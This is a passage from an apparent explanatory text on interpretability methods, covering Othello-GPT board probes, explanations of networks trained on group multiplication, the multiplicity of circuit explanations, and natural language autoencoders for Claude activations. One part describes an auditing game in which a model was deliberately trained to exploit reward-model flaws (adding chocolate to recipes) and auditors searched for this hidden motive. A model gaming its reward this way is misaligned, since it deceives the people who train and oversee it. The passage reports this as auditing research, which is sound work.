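| Best accuracy at any layer | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Average errors after changing a disc's colour | not reported | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Average errors after erasing a disc | not reported | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Without any edit, the averages were about 2.7 for both kinds of change.

### What the new labels added

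If Li and colleagues had renamed "black" to G1, every probe would have scored the same. But "mine" covers black discs before one move and white discs before the next, so using that label is a different claim about what the activations have in common, and that claim could have been false.

The new labels also lead to a bolder prediction, that intervening with one fixed vector will turn a given disc into "mine" at any point in the game. If the relative labels are right, a fixed vector for "black" should not work this way, because it would have to make the disc "mine" before black's moves and "yours" before white's. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the prediction for their own vectors, but they did not report the same test with linear vectors for black and white. The comparison in the table therefore changes both the editing method and the labels.

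The results also improve less than the simplicity does. For changing a disc's colour, 0.10 and 0.12 are nearly the same, and Nanda and colleagues call the methods equally effective. The gap is wider for erasing a disc, but "empty" means the same in both labellings, so the switch to "mine" and "yours" cannot fully explain it.

Other evidence for the relative labels does not depend on the probes' accuracy. Nanda and colleagues examined the transformer's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head alternated between odd and even moves from one step to the next. Such heads would be less useful in a network that tracked black and white directly. For "empty", the researchers compared the probe's direction with the output of the first layer's heads when a square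 has been played. The two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, as expected if "empty" means "nobody has played here".

Nanda and colleagues say the episode illustrates the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a model that only has to find legal moves can treat black and white alike, even though those are the obvious labels for someone looking at a board. They also doubt that anyone can determine from the data alone which labels are natural. Suppose a model computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher might call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance. Both descriptions are true, but the second is more convenient for someone who wants to edit the force, because the formula for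 gravity uses the square.

Even the label "mine" is ambiguous. Nanda and colleagues assigned it by odd and even moves, which normally matches the player about to move. The two differ after someone misses a turn, so such games could show which one the network tracks.

### Did the probe find the board or compute it?

A probe learns whatever its trainer asks it to learn, so a high score may reflect the probe's own ability. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews several such limitations of the method. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a check in which the same kind of probe also learns random labels. The network cannot have represented these labels, so any success with them belongs to the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure:

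selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

For example, a probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. A probe that scores 95% and 60% has a selectivity of 35 points and is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy.

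Li and colleagues used a different control, training their probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. The nonlinear probes got at least 25.4% of the squares wrong, so they could not work out the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. On the trained network, they might still have computed part of the board themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book from 2026, credits the linear result with resolving this worry. That seems mostly right, since a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and working out which discs have changed colour takes more than that.

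How much more is something Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured. He compared each probe with a floor, the accuracy that a classifier reaches from simple facts about the input. For Othello, those facts were which player had placed each disc, with no account of later captures. The ceiling was 1, because the moves determine the board completely. A probe's result is then the share of the gap it covers:

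(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the labels black, white and empty, the floor was 0.80 and the linear probe scored 0.74, which gives (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. This is worse than ignoring every capture. With the labels mine, yours and empty, the floor was 0.81 and the linear probe scored 0.99, which Garg puts at 92% of the gap. The linear probe can therefore recover the effect of captures, the hard part of following the game, when the labels are relative. Garg's nonlinear probe for colour covered only 45% of the gap, but Li and colleagues trained a much more accurate one, so the low figure is partly due to Garg's probe.

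None of these controls shows that the network uses the information a probe decodes. The edits provide that evidence for Othello-GPT, but it does not carry over to every game-playing model. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which studied models trained on chess, an adversary chose moves that caused a board probe to make more errors than usual, but this was not an effective way to make the models play illegal moves. The models' ability to follow the rules was therefore not closely tied to the board that the probe decoded.

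### A board or many local rules?

"E5 is mine" labels one direction, but "board" labels all the squares together and suggests that the model updates and uses a single picture of the game. Researchers still disagree about whether Othello-GPT has anything like that.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) think that language models trained on Othello learn a model of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models of different designs on the game and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that the directions for different squares share structure, which would be unexpected if the squares were represented as 64 unrelated facts.

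The 2024 LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the model works out the board from many independent rules, each about a small part of it. One rule applies when someone has played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the model's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. The model also has neurons that respond to patterns that make a particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the later layers matched 75.2% of them almost perfectly.

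In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for these rules. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "is D1 theirs?", to predict each neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons that a tree linked to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. The probability of the move fell below 1% of its former value in 5.8% of positions where that pattern made it legal, and in 1.5% of positions where a different pattern did. Switching off the neurons thus had roughly the effect expected from their labels, but the probability usually did not fall that far, so other mechanisms must also support the move.

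Local rules can be compatible with a board. The trees test whether squares are "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the rule about A4 updates those same labels. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and would also look like a mass of unrelated rules if it ran them all at once. Another noted that a transformer cannot feed its finished board for one move into its calculation of the next, which rules out the most obvious step-by-step method. These arguments concern how the model arrives at the 64 readings, which can be accurate either way.

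The label "board" explains less of the model's behaviour where the model seems to find legal moves without one. Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about the middle of the game onwards, in which the model computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. This became more common towards the end. Edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model uses the board there but apparently has other ways to find legal moves too.

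Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, object to probes more generally. If several descriptions of the game can be read from the activations, a probe cannot show which one the model relies on, and the probe's score depends on how the researcher writes the description down. To avoid this dependence, they propose randomly assigning a 0 or a 1 to every distinct board, training the model a little further on a small sample, and checking how it extends these values to other games. If the model relies on the board, two games that reach the same board should get the same value. Models trained on Othello tended instead to group games by their legal next moves, even when the boards differed. This weakens the claim that the board is the model's basic way of sorting positions, though it does not explain away the edits. The dependence on wording that Vafa and colleagues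 criticise also allowed Nanda and colleagues to find out how the model stores a disc.

Whether the label "board" fits may depend on the training games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier study by Vafa and others of a model trained on real championship games. The model accepted a move after one sequence but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A model trained on random games did not have these problems. Li and colleagues had also trained a championship version. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and their best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of its squares. Although the probe read most squares correctly, the findings of Vafa and others count against calling what it reads a board, because a player who knows the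 board does not need to know how the discs got there.

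## Two explanations of the same weights

The two groups who labelled Othello-GPT's discs differently at least agreed that the model tracked them. In another case, two groups trained networks of the same design on the same task and found many of the same patterns in the weights, but concluded that the networks followed different algorithms. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the networks by matrix multiplication, while *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used sets of permutations called cosets. Mathematicians understand the task completely, so it should have been easy to tell which explanation was right.

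### Multiplying shuffles

Three objects in a row can be shuffled in six ways, counting the shuffle that leaves them alone. The shuffle a swaps the last two objects, and b swaps the first two. Doing b and then a turns ABC into BAC and then into BCA. Mathematicians call the single shuffle with the same effect the product ab, which they read from right to left. The order matters, because doing a first gives ACB and then CAB.

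The six shuffles form a group. This means that the product of any two members is also a member, that (ab)c always equals a(bc), that one member changes nothing, and that every member has an inverse that undoes it. The networks learned the group called S5, which contains the 120 shuffles of five objects. The input is a pair of shuffles, a and b, and the network gives each of the 120 possible answers c a score:

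score(c) = k(c) + Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · max(0, lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b))

Each hidden unit i has a number lᵢ for every possible a and a number rᵢ for every possible b. It adds the two and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The numbers uᵢ(c) turn the unit's output into support for or against each answer, and k(c) is a constant. The networks first memorised the pairs in their training data and only much later began to get the others right, a pattern called grokking. Researchers agree on what the inputs and outputs mean but dispute what the hidden units do.

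### The matrix explanation

In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group so that the product of two members' matrices is the matrix of their product. For the group of shuffles of three objects, the simplest choice is a 3-by-3 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if the shuffle moves an object from place j to place i, and a 0 otherwise.

| | b, swap first two | a, swap last two | Product ab |
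|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |

Write ρ(a) for the matrix of a. The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal from top left to bottom right. Here it counts the objects that a shuffle leaves in place, so it is largest for the shuffle that changes nothing. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use this fact in three steps:

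1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each answer c the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

If c is the right answer, then c⁻¹ undoes ab and the trace is as large as it can be. In the example, the right answer scores 3, three of the wrong answers score 1 and the other two score 0.

If a network works this way, its scores should be sums of such traces. Chughtai and colleagues studied a network with 128 hidden units and found that two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its scores. The "sign" representation is 1 if a shuffle consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd, and the "standard" representation assigns each shuffle a 4 × 4 matrix. The same two accounted for all the variation in the numbers the network looked up for its inputs. Seven hidden units handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard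 one, and two were never active.

They also tested the explanation by removing parts of the hidden activations. The network's loss, a measure of its error, was normally about two millionths, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. Removing the part that matched the standard matrices of ab raised the loss to 7.55, while removing the parts that matched a or b alone made no difference. This is good evidence that the network depends on something that can be written as the matrix of ab, but it doesn't show how units that can only add two numbers and cut off negative totals multiply matrices.

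### The coset explanation

Three objects can be shuffled in six ways, and two of these shuffles leave the third object in place. Those two form a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the group of all six. Multiplying both of them by the same shuffle gives a coset, such as the two shuffles that move the third object to the front. The cosets of this subgroup sort the six shuffles by where they move the third object. Multiplying from the other side sorts them by which object they move to third place.

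Stander and colleagues proposed that each hidden unit checks whether the product lies in one particular coset. For example, a made-up unit for three objects checks whether the object that starts in place 3 ends in place 1. This happens if b moves the object to some place and a moves the contents of that place to place 1. Let rᵢ(b) be −2, 0 or 2 if b moves the object to place 1, 2 or 3. Let lᵢ(a) be 2, 0 or −2 if a moves the contents of place 1, 2 or 3 to place 1. The table gives their sums.

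| | a takes from place 1 | a takes from place 2 | a takes from place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b moves it to place 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| b moves it to place 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| b moves it to place 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The total is zero exactly when the object ends up in front. If the total is positive, the unit is active and lowers the score of every answer that would put the object in front. A negative total also means the object is not in front, but the unit outputs zero, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. Similar units for the other starting and finishing places rule out the other wrong answers. With five objects there are 25 combinations of starting and finishing place.

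This explanation predicts that lᵢ and rᵢ will take only a few values each, one per coset. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the shuffles of six objects, and compared every unit with every subgroup. For over 99.2% of the units, sorting the shuffles into the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in the unit's values, and for most of those units the values had almost no variation left within each coset. Removing the units that did not fit did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

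The explanation also predicts what should happen if someone tampers with the units, because all that matters is whether a total is zero.

| Change to the S5 networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the numbers for a and b | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the numbers for a only | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% |
| Use the absolute value of each total | 100% |

The last change, taking the absolute value, lets one unit do what otherwise takes two. It lowered the loss even though the networks had never trained with it. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this. They also found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied any matrices, apart from the single number for the sign.

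They could still account for the evidence about traces. In the example with three objects, the trace for an answer c equals the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place. If ab gives BCA, the trace is 3 when c also gives BCA, 1 when c gives BAC, and 0 when c gives ABC. This is also the number of "this object ends up here" cosets that c and ab share. A network that multiplies matrices and a network that counts cosets would therefore give the same scores, so a researcher could not tell them apart by their scores.

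### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both groups had missed. For three objects, this structure can be drawn as an equilateral triangle. Each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners to corners. Suppose a unit's number for a shuffle is the height of one chosen corner along a fixed axis after the shuffle. If the axis is suitably tilted, the three possible heights are 2, 0 and −2, as in the made-up unit. The heights depend only on where the corner lands, so they are constant on cosets. They are also weighted sums of the entries of the 2 × 2 matrices for the rotations and reflections, so they fit the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had found.

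For S5, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set. They prove that a list of numbers has this form exactly when it is constant on cosets and built from the entries of one irreducible representation, meaning one that doesn't split into smaller ones. Each earlier explanation described individual units correctly but left out how the units combine. The coset explanation, for example, requires certain totals to be zero but doesn't specify the other totals. Heights of 2, 1.9 and −2 would also put the zeros in the right places, but some of the other totals would be only 0.1, and the network could easily get those cases wrong. In the ρ-set explanation, all the units for one representation share an axis, and there is a unit for every pair of points.

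The new explanation also solved the puzzle of why networks learned one of S5's two representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete set requires 25 units for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the network. Someone who understands how it works should be able to guarantee a high accuracy with less computation. Their program does this in four steps:

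1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair, find the margin by which the right answer beats the next best one in the idealised network.
3. Work out the most that this margin could shrink in the real network, by adding the possible error in the right answer's score to the possible error in a wrong answer's score.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this total.

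If the margin is 3 and each score can be off by at most 1, the margin can shrink by at most 2, so the real network must get that pair right. If each score could be off by 2, the margin could shrink by 4, so the pair doesn't count, even if the network gets it right. The resulting percentage therefore can't exceed the true accuracy, and a false explanation can only produce a poor guarantee. The ρ-set explanation saves computation because its idealised network has the same margin for every pair, so the program needs to check only one pair. Running every pair takes time proportional to the number of units times the cube of the group's size, and the ρ-set proof replaces the cube with a square.

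Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on S5.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. When the researchers inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that their explanation did not fit many of them, because the units did not share an axis or because some pairs of points were missing. In the 55 networks without these faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

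The matrix explanation has no row in the table. It doesn't specify how the units multiply, and Wu and colleagues report that they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. They warn against reading too much into the zero for cosets, because translating an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic about whatever the explanation left open. A bad guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a good one is strong evidence for it.

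They found the opposite weakness in interventions. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not work by cosets, the results went in the same direction. The original successes therefore supported the coset explanation less than they seemed to, although a failure would have counted heavily against it.

### Counting explanations of a tiny network

The group networks had one explanation that combined the other two. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would always leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

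There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). Another is (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x). They give the same output for every input but have different intermediate steps.

| x, y | x OR y | x AND y | x AND NOT y | y AND NOT x | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

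A unit's activations alone don't determine which step it performs, because that also depends on the cut-off above which an activation counts as 1. Suppose a unit's activations are 0, 1, 1.2 and 2.2 for the inputs (x, y) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the cut-off is 0.5, the unit computes x OR y. If it is 2, the unit computes x AND y, and if it is 1.1, the unit copies x. These are different operations, whereas the two descriptions of the AND/OR gate differ only in which voltage stands for 1. Méloux and colleagues did not count swaps of 0 and 1 as separate readings.

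They searched in two ways, based on two common strategies for explaining networks. In the first, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and then listed every consistent way to read each circuit's units as logical operations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each.

The second search started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where its steps might happen. Matches are tested with an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. If the match is right, the network and the algorithm should give the same output. Take the first way of building XOR, with inputs 1 and 1. Both intermediate steps are 1, so the output is 0. For inputs 0 and 1, the AND step is 0. Copying that 0 into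 the first calculation changes its output to 1. If a unit in the network performs the AND step, copying its activation between the same two runs should also change the network's output from 0 to 1. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges in which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

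Other networks gave similar results. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had only one circuit with only one reading. Training a network on up to four operations at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer units to spare. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

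The counts from the first search probably overstate the problem. A circuit qualifies if it can compute XOR on its own, whether or not the full network depends on it, and adding an unnecessary unit to a valid circuit may produce another. The 159 matches are more troubling because each passed an intervention test.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of an algorithm to units or groups of units. Many researchers also match steps to other directions in activation space, for the same reasons that led people from studying neurons to studying features. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if researchers allow any mapping between steps and activations, including non-linear ones.

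In their version of the interchange intervention, a function called an alignment map first converts a layer's activations into the same number of new variables. The researcher assigns some of these variables to each step of the algorithm, exchanges them between two runs, and converts the result back into activations. The network then finishes its calculation. The map only has to be reversible. It can be a simple rotation, or it can bend and stretch the space in arbitrarily complicated ways.

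Sutter and colleagues prove that any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map and some fairly weak assumptions hold. These assumptions include that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs on the inputs in question, that different inputs always produce different activations (input-injectivity), and that every possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it (output-surjectivity).

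These assumptions are enough to cause trouble, roughly because activations that differ for every input can be used to identify the input. Suppose a layer has only one activation, which is 17, 23, 31 or 58 for the four inputs of XOR. A lookup table can convert each number into the value of "x OR y", although the layer has not computed it. After an exchange, a sufficiently complicated map can also compute the algorithm's output and set activations that make the network produce the same output. The map then contains the algorithm's steps. Researchers similarly worried that nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT might have computed the board themselves. Interventions were supposed to remove that worry, but it returns if the researcher can choose any map.

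Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps for networks that could not do the task. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on small networks with random weights. On sentences like Munigety's about Mary, John and the drink, the maps reached 100% for language models with random weights, and they also worked for trained models that were too small to solve the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map may therefore indicate something about what a network has learned, even where the map's accuracy does not.

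### Choosing among explanations that pass

The most direct response is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues say that the problem does not arise if only linear maps are allowed, and most researchers already work this way. Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which is evidence that the restriction suits some networks. But the restriction depends on networks storing information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Researchers may miss those concepts if they allow only linear maps, but they can find whatever they look for if they allow any map, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise. A restriction also would not produce a single explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches without nonlinearly transforming the space of activations.

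Another response is to prefer shorter explanations, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In their experiments, simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one, and they ask why one extra unit should be a reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in stricter tests that also require a justification for everything an explanation leaves out. The proofs about group networks make the preference for brevity more exact by measuring how much computation an explanation saves and how much accuracy it still guarantees. These measures can still leave a choice, for example between a fast proof of 80% accuracy and a slower proof of 95%.

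Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be one right way to divide up a network. They suggest judging each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose. Biologists similarly study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these levels is the only correct one. It may be a mistake to ask which division is true when sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations into coarser or finer features.

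This is persuasive for explanations at different levels of detail, but it does not fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations that have the same purpose and simplify in the same way. They accept that a person who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works. They also point out that physicists work with two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities and make identical predictions. But someone who wants to know whether a unit computes AND or OR would still have no answer.

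Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the latter of whom also worked on the ρ-set explanation, argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a trained network contains a unique idealised explanation of its own behaviour. This explanation consists of the computations the network performs on what it has learned to represent, and any other explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the idealised one. Specifically, they call an explanation faithful on a set of data if the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations on that data.

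The definition is stricter than a comparison of outputs. "Flow is half the rain" fails because it gives no values for h1 and h2. A name like "cold-weather unit" also fails because it gives no value for h1 on any particular day. Someone has to turn the name into a formula before there is anything to compare.

A copy of the weights matches every activation perfectly, so faithfulness can't be the only requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be short and to help people understand. A bigger problem is that most explanations are not written in terms of activations. "x OR y" is 0 or 1, while the unit's activation may be 1.2, so someone has to choose a rule for converting between them. Méloux and colleagues found that several rules can work equally well, and if any rule is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' result applies again.

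The definition is easiest to apply when an explanation gives numbers. The ρ-set explanation gives a formula for every hidden unit, and in about half of the group networks the formulas are close enough to the real activations to prove that the network is highly accurate. The coset explanation specifies where each unit's total is zero but not its other values. The matrix explanation predicts that the product of two matrices can be recovered from the hidden layer as a whole, but not how active any single unit will be.

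## Sentences as labels: natural language autoencoders

An English description of an activation isn't numerical, so nobody can measure its error by subtracting it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues address this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, published in May 2026. They train one language model to turn an activation into a few sentences and another to turn those sentences back into an activation. The sentences count as good if the second activation is close to the first.

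These labels cover much more than the short labels on neurons and features. Each describes everything in one layer at one token. For the river network, that would be the pair (6, 4) on the first day. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, which is called the target model.

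1. Run the target model on a text and record its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Scale h to length 1.
2. Give h to the first copy, the verbalizer, inside a fixed prompt where a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes an explanation z.
3. Give z to the second copy, the reconstructor, which stops at the layer that h came from. It sees neither h nor the original text, and outputs an estimate AR(z).
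4. Adjust both copies to reduce the average error.

The quantity that training minimises is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it writes several explanations of the same activation and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

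Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula compares only lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements are true.

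McDermott's renaming test has a close counterpart here. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cat" wherever it now writes "dog", and the reverse, and the reconstructor undid the swap before reading. Write S for the swap. Doing it twice restores the text, so

‖h − AR(S(S(z)))‖² = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

for every activation. The FVE stays the same, although the explanations now get cats and dogs the wrong way round. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reconstruction error requires an explanation to be readable or to have any relation to what the activation contains.

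Two other parts of the training connect the words to English. The first is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at a random point and described what a language model must be "thinking about" there. When a snippet about Korean history ended with "the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the dynasty's name had to be completed. The verbalizer learned to produce such descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this stage, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so its descriptions were guesses about the activations. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

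The second is a penalty for drifting away from the warm start. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the probability that the verbalizer now gives to the next token w, and q(w) is the probability it gave right after the warm start. D is zero when the two agree. The penalty discourages private codes, but it also keeps the verbalizer close to Claude's way of describing things, whether or not Claude was right.

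The researchers also tested directly whether the explanations contained a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### A rhyme, a language and a hidden motive

The best-known evidence for the method involves a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 completes it with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, so the researchers tested whether this reflected a plan. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

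Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

They then added Δ to the target model's activation at that one token:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled. When they replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, instead of adding a difference to it, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme at all. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes. In Opus 4.6 the plan may be in another layer or spread over several tokens.

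In a second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five conversations they examined, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the right language well before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. Those examples strongly support the hypothesis because anyone can read them without an NLA. They do not confirm every detail in the explanations, such as the suggestion that the model suspected the user was Russian.

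The third piece of evidence is an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from invented documents that reward models score this highly. An AI agent then had to discover why the model behaved this way. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data that caused the behavior, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

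The verbalizer in this game began as a copy of the doctored model, so its weights contained traces of the invented documents. Its sentences about reward models may therefore have come partly from information stored in those weights and not from the activation. The source may not matter to an auditor, but a sentence that comes from the verbalizer's weights is not a label for the activation.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide stronger evidence that explanations contain useful information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The much larger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better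 from the text alone, so the text contained the clues, but the small model could not turn them into an answer.

### False claims about the text

A reader can check some statements in an explanation against the text that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model do this for the Opus 4.6 NLA. It judged 64% of claims about general themes to be true, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about specific details. One explanation for the Korean text cited a historical source that was not in the text. In the rabbit case, an explanation quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

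False claims remained about equally common throughout training. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for themes rather than relying on single claims. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

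Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found more errors in the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. Depending on the model, the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the explanations' claims. For a sentence giving the musician Jonn Hart's real name, one explanation offered three different names, all wrong. Yet the explanations evidently contained a lot of information about the text, because a language model given only the explanations could pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

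When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models, false claims and bad writing increased along with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Better reconstruction therefore does not prevent false claims. The correlations don't establish that it causes them, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly.

The reconstruction error can also ignore a true and informative statement. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions. The reconstructor's best guess, which must also have length 1, has an expected squared error of

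2 − 2‖m‖

where m is the average of the remaining directions. Left and right cancel, so m is zero and the error is 2, exactly as it was without the explanation. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, measures how well an explanation helps to remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation, which does reward "horizontal". With this reward, false claims increased less during training.

### Starting from deliberately false descriptions

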